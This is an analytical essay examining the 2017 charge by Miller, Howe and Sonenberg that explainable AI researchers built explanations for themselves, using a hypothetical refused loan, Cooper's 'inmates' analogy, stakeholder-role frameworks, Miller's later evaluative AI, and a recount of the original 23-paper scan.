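# The charge that explainable AI researchers built explanations for themselves

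## What the charge says and where it came from

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that let people understand why an AI system produced an output or how it behaves in general. The field exists because most successful AI systems now learn their behaviour from data, and even the engineers who train them often cannot tell why they gave one answer and not another. In *Explainable AI* (2017), Miller, Howe and Sonenberg of the University of Melbourne accused the field, which was partly their own, of serving the wrong people. They wrote that "most of us as AI researchers are building explanatory agents for ourselves" and not for the intended users. They compared this to inmates running the asylum, an image they took from a book on software design.

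### A refused loan

Suppose a woman asks a bank for a loan of $20,000. A model trained on the records of past borrowers puts her chance of defaulting at 31 per cent. The bank refuses anyone above 20 per cent, so the loan officer turns her down, and she asks why. (The case and its figures are imaginary.)

The bank could answer with a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input a number for how much it moved the model's output. Say the average applicant has an estimated risk of 12 per cent. The attribution then divides the gap between 12 and 31 among the facts on her form:

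| Input | Her value | Effect on estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Existing debt | $15,000 | +11 points |
| Missed payments, past year | 1 | +9 points |
| Time in current job | 8 months | +3 points |
| Income | $42,000 | −4 points |

The bank could instead give her a counterfactual explanation, a change to the input that would have changed the output. If she had owed $6,000 instead of $15,000, with everything else the same, the model would have estimated her risk at below 20 per cent and she would have got the loan. She can act on this, but it leaves out the missed payment. The table covers all four inputs, but to make much sense of the numbers she has to know what a point of estimated risk is and what average the table starts from.

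For an image, a feature attribution is a saliency map, a heatmap over the pixels. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) shows one from a traffic-monitoring system, with red over the parts of the picture that contributed most to the system's classifying the road as congested.

The loan officer in this story is an end user, a person who acts on a system's output, usually without training in machine learning. A doctor who reads a diagnostic score is another. The applicant is an affected person, someone the system makes decisions about. The technical audience includes the engineers and data scientists who built the model, the validators who check it before the bank may use it, and the auditors who examine it later. Preece and colleagues had earlier made a finer division into six roles, including the people whose data trained the system, who here are the past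 borrowers.

These people want different things from an explanation. According to Preece and colleagues, developers mainly want quality assurance (help with testing and debugging), while users want help deciding whether to act on an output or justifying what they did. Preece and colleagues also remarked that users, unlike the other groups, generally do not write the papers. They gave no count for this, but a literature that one group writes could drift towards that group's needs.

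### The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s

A similar drift had happened before with expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist by applying hand-written if-then rules. MYCIN, a research prototype from the early 1970s, diagnosed bloodstream infections and could display the rules that had contributed to a diagnosis. These explanations took little work to produce because the program already worked by chaining readable symbols together, so its builders only had to print a record of the steps, known as a trace. A lending system of the period might have printed that rule 14 fired because debt exceeded a third of income, that rule 31 fired because rule 14 had fired and the file showed a missed payment, and that the applicant was therefore high risk.

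The program's machinery determined the form of such an explanation, regardless of who would read it. According to Preece and colleagues, end users found the traces largely unintelligible, because specialists did not recognise the program's way of reasoning as similar to their own. They report that developers struggled too, because the traces were often complex, so the case is an imperfect precedent for the charge. Developers were still better off than the doctors, because they knew the machinery and could use even an awkward trace for testing.

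Researchers responded to the users' difficulty by rebuilding the rule collections so that the reasoning would look more familiar to experts. By then the commercial boom was effectively over, and the work had little influence. However, a 1991 article by Swartout, Paris and Moore on designing expert systems for explanation was still on the reading list of the workshop to which Miller and colleagues submitted their paper.

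### The revival

The systems that came next had nothing comparable to print. A neural network stores what it has learned as a very large set of numbers, so there is no list of rules behind the applicant's 31 per cent. Researchers therefore began to treat the model as a black box and explain it from the outside. The best known of these methods is LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016. It explains a single decision of any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes such as "will repay" and "will default".

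To explain the refused loan with LIME, an analyst would make many slightly altered copies of the application, such as one with a little less debt and another with a little more income. The analyst would run every copy through the bank's model and fit a simple weighted sum that approximates the model's outputs for applications close to this one, with the weights serving as the explanation. SHAP, a method from 2017, uses an idea from game theory. It averages how much each input adds to the output across all combinations of the other inputs. These contributions add up to the difference between this application's output and the average output, as in the table above.

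Funding became available at about the same time. In August 2016, DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, invited proposals for a four-year programme. The call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), named its target as an end user who depends on an AI system's output, such as an intelligence analyst who needs to know why an algorithm has recommended some activity for further investigation. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) added that this user is an expert in the subject at hand but not in machine learning. That description fits the loan officer but not the applicant.

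Gunning and Aha likewise wrote in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the aim was to create systems whose decisions end users can understand and appropriately trust. Since a major funder had included users in the paper's opening pages, the charge cannot mean that nobody in XAI had thought of them.

DARPA's plan for dividing the work is more ambiguous. It expected eight to twelve teams to build explainable systems, at roughly $800,000 to $2 million per team per year, and one team to work on the psychology of explanation. Each building team had to pair a machine learning group with a group in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, so the imbalance is smaller than it looks. But officials also told applicants that explanations did not have to be tailored to the user's expertise. They wanted evaluations with people, which could start as small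 informal pilots and grow. The programme ran from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, a software toolkit project that grew out of it.

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg wrote their paper for a workshop on explainable AI (XAI), held in Melbourne in late August 2017 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). Raymond Sheh gave the opening talk, which was about how to match kinds of explanation to the needs of different users, according to his Intelligent Robots Group. This suggests that at least some of the audience was already thinking about the problem.

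### Cooper's inmates

Alan Cooper, nicknamed the "father of Visual Basic" for his work on that programming tool, wrote software for years before founding a design consultancy. His book *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum* came out at the end of the 1990s, and the XAI paper cites a later edition (Cooper, 2004). Cooper argued that frustrating software results from letting programmers, the inmates of the title, decide what it will be like. He called this an "inadvertent hijacking of the industry by technical experts". A review on ITBusiness.ca, a Canadian technology site, quoted the line behind the title: "We have let the inmates run the asylum."

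The word "inadvertent" matters because the mechanism Cooper had in mind needs no bad intentions. Managers draw up a long list of features and set a shipping date. The programmers reply that they can't build everything by then, and the two sides bargain over what to cut. But the programmers estimate how long each feature will take, so they can get any item cut by giving it a long estimate. Vaguely defined items get the longest estimates, and these are typically the ones that concern how people will interact with the program. Menus and dialog boxes get priority because they are familiar and easy to code.

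One of his cases is WriteNow, a word processor that shipped more copies to universities in 1987 than Microsoft Word did. Its makers met their deadline by repeatedly leaving out endnotes, but they lost the university market.

Cooper also thought temperament played a part. He jokingly classed programmers as *Homo logicus*, a species that gives up simplicity for control and focuses on what is possible at the expense of what is probable. In 1999 he told an audience of more than 2,500 engineers that they were the inmates, and by his own account they gave him a standing ovation. Some programmers still took offense at the book, and Cooper apologised to them in the 2004 foreword. He wrote that he did not blame programmers, who were victims of a process that gave them too little time and guidance, and that executives were responsible for that process.

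Cooper proposed interaction design, in which specialists would work out what particular people want to get done before anyone wrote code. They would use "personas", detailed descriptions of imagined users. The reviewer at ITBusiness.ca pointed out that Cooper had been selling interaction design for several years.

### From software to explanations

Miller and colleagues applied Cooper's argument about programmers and interfaces to AI researchers and explanations. The people who understand a model best decide what counts as a good explanation of it, and the three expected this to fail in many cases. A data scientist can easily read the "+11 points" in the loan table, for example, and may never notice that the applicant cannot. Miller and colleagues called their title "deliberately tongue-in-cheek" but insisted that the parallels were real. They backed the charge with a quick scan of 23 papers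 and a longer argument from psychology. They asked researchers to draw on what social scientists know about how people explain, and to test explanations on people.

The second request does not come from Cooper. He wanted to move design decisions to another profession, and in his 2004 foreword he praised a company that had stopped all usability testing of finished products to put the effort into design beforehand. Miller and colleagues left the design of explanations to AI researchers, provided they read more widely and worked with social scientists, and gave testing a much larger role than Cooper did.

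The analogy is also loose because Cooper's programmers shipped products to customers, who could stop buying them. A paper on an explanation method can succeed without any end users, because other researchers review and cite it. This makes the worry more plausible in XAI than it was in software, but it also makes the charge harder to prove against any given paper, which may never have been meant for end users.

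Miller and colleagues qualified their charge. They did not ask every XAI paper to include an experiment with people. Especially for methods at an early stage, they accepted proxy measures of usefulness, which researchers can compute without participants. They also said the field had excellent research, and gave LIME as their example.

### How strong a charge?

The charge varied in strength from the start. In the 2017 abstract, it begins as a warning that XAI "risks a similar fate" to badly designed software. In the next sentence, it becomes a claim that most researchers are already building for themselves. The "us" in that sentence includes the authors.

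Miller went further in December 2018, in an invited talk at a workshop of OZCHI, the Australian conference on human-computer interaction. In the abstract, which appears in *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (Madumal, Singh and colleagues, 2018), he repeats both 2017 sentences almost word for word, then promises to demonstrate that "most work in explainable AI is ignorant of the social sciences". The organisers are about as blunt in their own announcement, writing that researchers do much of their XAI work "in a vacuum", with only their intuition of what makes a good explanation. This is hardly independent confirmation, since Madumal and colleagues all worked at Miller's university and two of the organisers had a paper with him at the same workshop.

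Agreement from the DARPA side carries more weight. In an abstract for a workshop on explainable planning, published by the automated planning conference ICAPS (2018), David Aha wrote that the programme was raising awareness that "AI researchers need to collaborate with social scientists". His statement supports the remedy, but it is not an admission that most researchers were building explanations for themselves.

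By July 2021 the tone had softened. The slides of Miller (2021), in *Explainable AI*, keep the old title. In them, Miller asks "Fellow inmates" to validate their methods on human behaviour "at some point" and "Wardens" to help connect XAI with the social sciences.

Ignorance of the social sciences is a separate fault from building for oneself, though. LIME's inventors cited no social science of the kind Miller and colleagues were looking for, but they were praised for running their own experiments on how people judge explanations. Another researcher could cite a lot of psychology without ever meeting the people, such as loan officers, who would use the explanations. Counting citations is therefore a fair test of the 2018 wording but a much weaker test of the 2017 wording, which depends on who "the intended users" are. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg never defined that phrase.

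## The theoretical argument and the reply that explanations have several audiences

Miller and colleagues never set out their argument step by step, but it amounts to five premises:

1. An explanation succeeds only if the person receiving it understands it.
2. Many of the people who should receive explanations of AI systems are not AI experts.
3. Social scientists have documented how people explain things to one another.
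4. People who know a system well misjudge what others will understand about it.
5. XAI researchers have relied on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation.

If all five premises are true, many explanations will fail the people who receive them, and researchers could have avoided some of these failures by reading more psychology. The premise about social science matters only to the remedy, because engineers could still be misjudging what loan applicants need from an explanation even if psychologists had learned nothing about the subject.

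None of the five is obviously false, but some have much better support than others.

### Must the recipient understand?

The 2017 paper opens with a passage from the psychologist Denis Hilton, who wrote that the verb "to explain" has three places, as in "someone explains something to someone." On this view, the table of risk points from the refused loan is not an explanation until someone reads and understands it.

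Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, built the same idea into their definitions. An explanation is the information a system gives about the cause of its output, and an interpretation is the understanding that someone gains from it. A system is interpretable to a person to the extent that she gains this understanding and can use it, so the same table can be interpretable to the data scientist but not to the applicant. The philosopher Carlos Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, took a similar position about opacity. He borrowed a definition on which a system is opaque only relative to a particular person at a particular time, when that person lacks some of the knowledge relevant to explaining what the system does.

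But Zednik allowed that the person affected by a decision need not always understand the explanation, as long as somebody does. Society already trusts scientists with knowledge that laypeople cannot follow, and it might likewise trust experts to understand AI. An expert witness could protect an applicant's rights by testifying in court about a bank's model, even if the applicant could not follow the analysis. Zednik did not think this excused a bank from telling applicants why it had refused them.

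It is also not enough for people to understand an explanation. Miller and colleagues cite experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo in which people disproportionately preferred simple explanations to more probable ones. A designer who aims only for explanations that people understand and accept could end up giving them simple falsehoods. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) describes a bank that tells a rejected applicant she would have got the loan with a higher income, a longer job tenure and a smaller request. She understands the explanation, but the bank leaves out that she would also have got the loan if she had been a man. The premise still holds, since it states only a necessary condition, but a field that fully satisfied it could still mislead people.

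### Who the recipients are

The second premise is true of most systems that affect the public. Tomsett and colleagues applied their six roles to web advertising, route planning, lending, medical advice, bail and a military strike. Of these roles, only creators have to know how to build a system. Even examiners, a role that sounds technical, include a defendant's lawyers in the bail case and tribunal jurors in the military one.

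A hospital case study supports the point. In *Explainable AI, but explainable to whom?*, Gerlings, Jensen and Shollo (2021) studied the development of a system for classifying COVID-19 patients for intensive care. They found that the development team, medical experts, decision makers and a wider audience needed different explanations.

However, this doesn't settle who a particular research paper is for. Most people with a stake in a lending model are laypeople, but a paper on debugging lending models may have no lay readers. The premise is secure for AI systems in use, but much less so for the literature that Miller and colleagues were criticising.

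### What social scientists know about explaining

Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed this research at length, drawing on a survey of more than 250 publications. (The journal version came out in 2019, and later authors usually cite it by that year.) Three of the main findings were already in the shorter 2017 paper:

- Why-questions are contrastive: someone who asks why Mr Jones opened the window may want to know why he didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, and "because he was hot" does not answer that.
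- People select one or two causes from the many behind an event, and they favour abnormal events and human actions.
- Explaining is a form of conversation, so people expect an explainer to say only what is true, relevant and necessary.

The review adds that people find causes more satisfying than probabilities. These findings seem to favour the counterfactual explanation in the loan case. The applicant wants to know why the bank refused her instead of approving her, and "you owed $15,000 and not $6,000" gives her one cause and a contrast, while "+11 points of estimated risk" gives her a statistic.

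But not all of these documented findings are settled. Miller and colleagues warn XAI researchers against two influential theories that some still cite, Hempel and Oppenheim's 1948 account of explanation as logical deduction and Kelley's 1967 covariation model of how people assign causes. Social scientists have since replaced both. An AI researcher who consulted psychology in the 1970s might have built on a theory that psychologists later gave up. Some philosophers also dispute the finding about contrast. Ruben doubts that all causal explanations are contrastive and thinks traditional theories can handle the ones that are. Borrowing from another field also carries risks, and *XAI is in trouble*, by Weber, Johs and colleagues, traces some of XAI's problems to AI researchers who fell into the pitfalls of interdisciplinary work.

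Miller concentrated on everyday explanations, which answer why a particular thing happened, because he thought users lose trust when they can't understand particular decisions. An engineer who wants to know whether the model goes wrong for self-employed applicants is asking about a general pattern instead. Selecting only some causes helps the applicant but could seriously hinder an auditor, because the omitted cause may be the discriminatory one. Miller lists debugging among the applications of explanation, so it is unclear how far he wanted the findings about everyday explanations to apply to an engineer's tools.

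### Whether experts misjudge other people

The charge depends heavily on the fourth premise, which has the least evidence behind it. Miller and colleagues asserted it in 2017, and Miller repeated it in the review, where he wrote that the experts who best understand a model "are not in the right position" to judge what is useful to lay users. Both times the idea came from Cooper, who was writing about ordinary software.

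A direct test would be easy to design. Someone could ask XAI researchers to predict which explanations loan applicants will understand, then compare the predictions with what the applicants understood. Miller and colleagues cite no such test.

The premise is still plausible. The expert systems of the 1980s offer some support, although their traces also confused developers. Preece and colleagues warned that users can find a heatmap hard to interpret when the highlighted region matches nothing meaningful in the picture, and that a more convincing heatmap may only confirm what the viewer already believed. They did not measure how often this happens. Even if experts have poor judgement about laypeople, they can correct it by running experiments.

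### Whether researchers relied on intuition

According to Miller, "most work in explainable artificial intelligence uses only the researchers' intuition" of what makes a good explanation. His evidence was the 2017 scan, which recorded whether papers cited relevant social science and whether they tested on people.

Researchers can run their own experiments instead of citing social science or relying on intuition, as LIME's inventors did. A reader could reasonably suspect that a paper's authors relied on intuition only if the paper had neither social science citations nor human data, and even then the authors might have talked to users without reporting it.

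*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) also overstated the finding. It reported that none of the papers on the reading list had used social science research on explanation, but the scan had found a few that did.

### Three meanings of "for ourselves"

Even if every premise holds, "building for ourselves" could mean that researchers were the audience for the explanations, that their intuition set the standard for a good one, or that they were the ones who benefited.

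The wording of the charge shifts between these claims. The 2017 abstract contrasts "ourselves" with "the intended users", which sounds like a claim about the audience. The body of the paper is mostly about the standard, since its objection is to letting experts decide what a good explanation is. Martens and colleagues revived the inmates phrase to describe research "driven by the interests of the researchers rather than actual AI application needs", which is closer to a claim about who benefits.

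| Reading | What it alleges | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Researchers designed explanations for people like themselves | Whom papers name as their users |
| Standard | Researchers' intuition decided what counted as good | Whether papers use findings about recipients or data from them |
| Benefit | Researchers gained and other people did not | Whether anyone decides better or finds more faults |

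The audience a team has in mind does not determine how it judges its work. Cooper's programmers were building for paying customers but went wrong because they judged the product by their own tastes. An XAI team could likewise want to help doctors and still pick its heatmaps by eye. Another team could build a tool for a technical audience, such as engineers, and improve it through careful trials with them instead of relying on its own intuition.

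*Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, a position paper, argues that tools for explaining finished models have had limited impact on the people downstream of the research, including model developers. If that is right, XAI researchers may have built tools for engineers that gave the engineers little benefit.

Researchers can also benefit from explanations that nobody uses. Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, pointed out that academics build their careers on technical work, and that machine learning conferences will publish a supposedly interpretable algorithm more readily than a paper on what "interpretable" means. Srinivas, in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, describes a survey, done with a language model, in which most XAI papers at three leading conferences proposed new methods and very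 few dealt with applications, evaluation or definitions. This fits Lipton's account of the incentives, although a new method may prove useful.

So evidence for one reading does not settle the others. Loan applicants who cannot follow a SHAP table have not benefited from it, but its inventors may never have designed it for them. Even if interviews find that mostly engineers use explanations at work, the inventors may not have had engineers in mind.

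### What Miller and colleagues conceded

The concessions in the 2017 paper narrow the charge a good deal. Miller and colleagues did not require every paper to include human experiments, accepted proxy measures, and said that purely computational problems were also of interest. Someone who finds a way to compute SHAP values in half the time can therefore demonstrate the improvement by timing the computation.

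They also qualified their case for using social science. Some models may be simple enough that nobody needs to select among the causes, and a picture can sometimes show many causes at once. They recommended the existing literature as a sound starting point for the many researchers who couldn't learn from their own experiments how people judge explanations.

They did insist that somebody test the explanations on people "eventually". They agreed with the machine learning researchers Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim that the field must respect the time and effort such evaluations take if it wants to have an impact on the real world.

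No single paper is therefore at fault merely for having no participants. Any fault would lie with the field as a whole, where proxy studies may pile up without anyone following them with human ones. But Miller and colleagues never said what share of papers should test on people, or how many years they meant by "eventually", so two readers could agree on every count and still disagree about whether the field had a problem.

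### The reply: engineers and auditors are users too

The natural reply to the charge is that if explanations are relative to their recipients, one that only an engineer can follow may be perfectly good for an engineer. Most of this reply can be drawn from the work on roles and stakeholders, although nobody involved presented that work as a rebuttal. Tomsett and colleagues even name Miller's review among the sources of their six roles.

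In this account of lending, the system's creators want to understand the model to improve it. Customer-facing staff need to enter the right data and pass on useful information, while their seniors want to be sure they are making good decisions. The applicant wants to know how to get a lower risk score or challenge the decision. Past borrowers may want to know what the bank does with their data, and a regulator may want to rerun old cases with altered inputs to see how much the decisions change.

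Some of these wishes conflict. A lender may worry that applicants who understand the system too well will game it, and so may not want to give them the explanation that would help them most.

Zednik explains why the technical audience might need something different from everyone else. He adapts a framework that the neuroscientist David Marr used to study the brain, and matches each role to a kind of question. A bank teller mostly asks what the system does, such as which date format it accepts. The applicant, the auditor and the officer who makes the decision ask why it produces a given output. They may want to know whether an output of 0.794 indicates a serious risk, or whether the model has learned to penalise a foreign place of birth. To answer these questions, an analyst relates the model's behaviour to facts about the world, such as people's incomes and birthplaces.

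Engineers also ask how the system gets from input to output, because they have to change it. Zednik imagines a model that has combined many facts into an internal category roughly equivalent to "foolhardy" and marks down the people who fall into it. An engineer who finds that category may be able to fix the model. Engineers sometimes even need to know where in the hardware a computation happens. Such an analysis would be useless to most applicants, but that doesn't make it defective. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) argues more bluntly that developers, users and courts need different information, and that an explanation suited to one role is useless to people in another.

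Preece and colleagues separated the communities using software engineering's distinction between verification and validation. Verification means checking whether the builders built the system right, and validation means checking whether they built the right system. Developers and theorists lean towards verification, so they want explanations tied to a model's inner workings. Users and people concerned with ethics care more about what the system does. Preece and colleagues explicitly declined to take sides between these groups.

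They suggested that one explanation might serve all of these audiences if it had layers. For a system that labels wildlife photographs, the bottom layer would be a saliency map for the label "gorilla". The next layer would name the meaningful features in the highlighted area, and the top layer would give examples showing that the system doesn't label humans as gorillas. Readers could open the layers they needed.

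*Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) comes close to saying that XAI researchers were serving one of several audiences. It derives four audiences from legal requirements: data science teams, the human operator, the people affected, and regulators, judges or auditors. It also states that XAI's designers aimed mainly to help data scientists understand and improve their models. If so, researchers did mostly build for people like themselves, without being dishonest about it.

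The reply works well if the charge is about audiences. It is much weaker against the claim about standards, because researchers can misjudge what a bank's model validators need as easily as what applicants need. The people who worked out the roles were also concerned about users. Preece and colleagues noted that users rarely contribute to the literature, and thought that failing to satisfy them would be the most likely cause of another "AI winter", a collapse in funding like the one that followed the expert systems.

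### Papers that did not name their audience

Miller could answer that a researcher may claim engineers as the audience only if the paper said so at the time. Several later works suggest that many papers didn't. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) describes most technical work in the field as assuming "a generic user". *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) gives each side some support, reporting that researchers often developed XAI algorithms either with no specific use in mind or mainly for model developers and AI researchers.

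It can be unclear who a method like LIME is for. Tomsett and colleagues list it among the methods that might help operators, such as the bank's front-line staff. Preece and colleagues, the same five people writing in the same year, call it a tool that developers use. Both are possible, but if a method's audience depends on who uses it, it is hard to say which audience its inventors failed to serve.

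Lipton made the sharper complaint that papers named an audience and then ignored it. His title comes from a reason he kept hearing machine learning researchers give for their work, that the doctor won't accept a neural network's diagnosis without an explanation. Yet he wrote of the doctors and other stakeholders that "few have bothered to ask what precisely they do want". This was his impression of the field, and he gave no count. If he was right, not every researcher can reply that explanations have several audiences, because one who justifies a method by what doctors need can hardly say afterwards that it was for engineers.

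Lipton's doubt also goes beyond the five premises. Psychology can show researchers how people explain things in general, but not what a particular loan officer needs at a given moment. And some demands may be impossible to meet. If people want evidence that a lender's model understands what a loan is, no explanation method can provide it, because an ordinary predictive model has no such understanding.

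The mismatch has lasted. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) reports that methods for explaining single predictions still offer limited support for communicating with particular groups, such as patients, although developers widely use them to debug models.

### A borrowed word

Some of the trouble comes from the word "explanation". Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that machine learning has "essentially re-purposed the term". Most XAI methods build a simple approximation of a complicated model, and these approximations are more like models in science than like the explanations people give one another. Newton's physics, for example, is an approximation that engineers use safely because they know it fails at very large and very small scales.

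They illustrate the danger with an insect. Suppose someone believes that a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee. If she learns that it has three wings, she will probably conclude that it is a bee that lost one. If it has only two, she may decide it is a fly. The first missing wing hardly affects her judgment and the second may change it, so no single weight for "wings" describes her reasoning. LIME's weights have the same limitation. The weight on debt may be accurate for applications similar to this one but quite wrong for someone who owes three times as much. A data scientist knows to check for this, but the applicant will probably take the number at face value.

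For people without that knowledge, Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer contrastive methods, including one of their own for finding counterfactual explanations. It searches for an altered application *c* that solves

min over *c*, max over *λ*:  *λ*(*f*(*c*) − *T*)² + *d*(*c*, *x*)

Here *x* is the real application, *f*(*c*) is the model's output for the altered one, and *T* is the output the applicant would need, say a risk of 19 per cent. The first term penalises missing that target, and the second, a measure of distance, penalises changing the application too much. *λ* sets the weight of the first term. In the loan example, the search might return the same application with a debt of $6,000. This answer doesn't approximate the model, so the applicant doesn't have to know where an approximation would be inaccurate. But it covers only one altered case, which may not be one she cares about.

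This analysis supports the reply's claim that LIME is a respectable tool for experts. It also gives some support to the charge, because it suggests that when researchers called such tools explanations, they led other people to expect something the methods could not reliably provide.

Martens and colleagues accept this reply but still make the charge. They hold that a good explanation depends on the goal, the stakeholder and the context, and they count at least five purposes, including winning acceptance for a system, justifying a decision, exposing faulty reasoning and improving the model. Yet they say that researchers' interests "arguably" drive the field. Their example of an incoherent explanation is a SHAP table given to a lay applicant as the reason for refusing her credit. They don't treat counterfactual explanations as a full solution, because telling an applicant that she would have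 got the loan with an income above $3,000 may reveal the bank's confidential threshold.

### Miller's change of mind

By 2023 Miller no longer thought that better explanations of a system's recommendations would be enough. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) describes two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what you should do and then defends that advice. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. Most explainable systems behave like Bluster, and Miller proposed building systems like Prudence, an approach he called evaluative AI.

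In his example, a doctor must choose among seven diagnoses for a skin lesion. The system narrows them to three without recommending one. If the doctor suspects basal cell carcinoma, the system shows that the lesion's colour, scarring and bleeding support that diagnosis, and that its asymmetric shape and itchiness count against it. She can then check the other two in the same way. A loan officer could likewise ask for the evidence for and against approving an applicant, without first seeing a recommendation from the model.

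Miller's reason was that people often don't engage with explanations at all. He had seen this himself in a study of expert board gamers, many of whom paid little attention to an AI assistant's recommendations or to the reasons it gave. He also thought the usual design conflicted with how good decision makers work. In a study of trainee anaesthetists that he cites, the best trainees jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

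This revises the original argument. In 2017, contrast was "perhaps the most important result" that social science had to offer XAI. Six years later, Miller described contrastive explanation as persuasive, because it gives reasons why the machine's choice beats the alternatives and never makes the case for an alternative. He kept the finding that people think in contrasts, but he wanted systems to compare any two options the user chose. On this view, the fault extended beyond researchers who had ignored social science to those who had followed his advice and built contrastive explanations of recommendations, which helped with the wrong task.

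He also partly accepted the reply, saying that explainable AI would remain useful in verification, regulation and scientific discovery, where nobody is choosing between a machine's recommendation and their own judgement.

The evidence for evaluative AI was thin at first. Miller reported that only three people out of more than 100 at a talk preferred Bluster. Preference is weak evidence, though, because the same paper cites experiments in which participants least liked the designs that best kept them from following bad advice. Miller also admitted that people might ignore evidence just as they ignore explanations, and that weighing it would take more effort.

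*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller, Sonenberg and colleagues, 2024) later tested the idea properly, in experiments comparing a system that gave evidence for and against each hypothesis with one that gave recommendations and one that gave only explanations. People who saw the evidence made more accurate decisions and relied less on the machine. They were also slightly more likely than those who got recommendations to disregard the machine when it was right.

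*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, considers the extra effort worthwhile where the stakes are high and the decision maker has time to explore. Miller set similar limits and allowed that recommendations may be better for decisions made at scale. A bank's decisions on thousands of small loans a day could well be an example.

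## The 2017 scan of 23 papers, recounted

Miller and colleagues supported the charge by scoring each paper on the reading list of the workshop they were writing for. They recorded whether it drew on social science and whether it included tests on people. They described this as a light scan, "merely illustrative" and far from comprehensive, but it is the only systematic evidence in the 2017 paper. They printed every score in an appendix, so anyone can recalculate the totals.

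### The reading list

The workshop's organisers had asked people to send in related papers and posted the list on the workshop's website. On 16 May 2017, the list had 23 items. Miller and colleagues gave two reasons for using it. XAI researchers had compiled it, so it showed what at least some of them considered relevant. The three had also contributed nothing to it, so they could not have chosen papers to suit their argument.

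The second reason is good, but the first is weaker because the list is a strange mixture. Seven of the items date from 2017, but one is from 1991 and three are from 2004 to 2008. The list includes LIME as well as a method for narrating a robot's travels, an analysis of neural networks using information theory, and a report on detecting events in videos.

They left out Tania Lombrozo's review of psychological research on explanation because it summarised the kind of work they wanted AI researchers to read. They judged 17 of the other 22 papers to be about XAI and five off topic. They scored the off-topic papers too, since they couldn't know why people had submitted them.

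### The scoring rules

For drawing on social science, which they labelled "data driven", a paper could score 0, 1 or 2:

- It scored 1 if at least one of its references was a qualifying work on explanation. Such a work had to have human explanation or causal attribution as a main topic and back its claims with experiments on people. It also had to come from outside computer science, or at least contribute to understanding explanation in general.
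- It scored 2 if, in addition, it described an algorithm for generating explanations that its authors had derived from such research.
- Otherwise it scored 0.

A paper scored 1 for "validation", meaning testing on people, if its evaluation used data from human behavioural studies, and 0 if it did not. Reviews and position papers had no method to evaluate, so they received "not applicable".

The first rule is lenient because a single passing citation earns a 1, but it is also strict because the cited work must contain experiments. That excludes most philosophy, even though Miller and colleagues introduced the scan as a search for influences from philosophy too. A team could have built its whole system on a philosopher's account of contrastive explanation and still scored 0. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found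 the rule unclear because they could not tell which computer science references were supposed to qualify.

### The recount

Miller and colleagues published totals for each criterion separately. Combining the two sets of scores in their appendix gives this table for the 17 on-topic papers:

| Drawing on social science | Tested on people | Did not test | Not applicable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
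| Scored 0 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| Scored 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Scored 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unclear | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 10 | 3 | 17 |

The unclear paper, on predicting strokes, cites a 1982 article that Miller and colleagues could not find. The shares hardly change when the off-topic papers are added, with 6 of 22 drawing on social science and 5 of 19 testing on people.

The recounted totals match the published ones, but the accompanying text doesn't match the scores. According to the text, "only four articles referenced relevant social science research", and one of those four built a model on it. According to the scores, five papers did; four scored 1 and one scored 2.

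The fifth paper is a 2005 survey of explanation in case-based reasoning, a technique in which a program solves new problems by looking up similar old ones. Miller and colleagues marked it "not applicable" for testing because, as a survey, it presented no algorithm or model. But by their own rule, a paper needs an algorithm to score 2. If the survey should have scored 1, then five of the 17 papers cited relevant social science and none built an explanation method on it. That would strengthen the charge slightly, because citing psychology is much easier than using it.

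The only other score of 2 went to an off-topic paper on how a program can learn concepts as people do. Miller and colleagues called it "mature work", but it is hard to see how a paper that isn't about explanation could meet a rule that requires an algorithm for generating explanations.

The combined table is less favourable to the charge. Of the fourteen on-topic papers that could be scored on both counts, six had neither relevant citations nor human data, or seven if the missing 1982 article does not qualify. Only these papers give reason to suspect that their authors relied on intuition. They are at most half of the fourteen, whereas Miller and colleagues had written "most of us". Miller and colleagues could fairly reply that one citation is poor evidence that a team set its intuition aside, but in that case the scan can't show how many teams relied on intuition.

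### What a score of 1 for testing could mean

At least one of the zeros for testing looks like a mistake. In *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015) wanted robots to choose plans that onlookers could understand. Their robot stacked blocks into towers. It could tell which blocks were heavy, but a human observer could not, so the robot's most efficient plan sometimes looked pointlessly long.

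The team showed 13 people videos of two plans for each of eight towers, one chosen for low cost and the other for being easy to follow. The participants labelled each action according to whether they could see its purpose, then rated the whole plan from 1 to 10. The plans designed to be easy to follow averaged 9.65, against 6.92 for the lowest-cost plans. This plainly counts as an evaluation with human data, yet the paper scored 0. The reading list cites the version due to appear at a 2017 conference, which may differ from the preprint. Changing the score to 1 would bring the number of papers that tested on people to five of the 14. This would also be the only on-topic paper to have done both things Miller and colleagues asked for, since it already had a 1 for social science.

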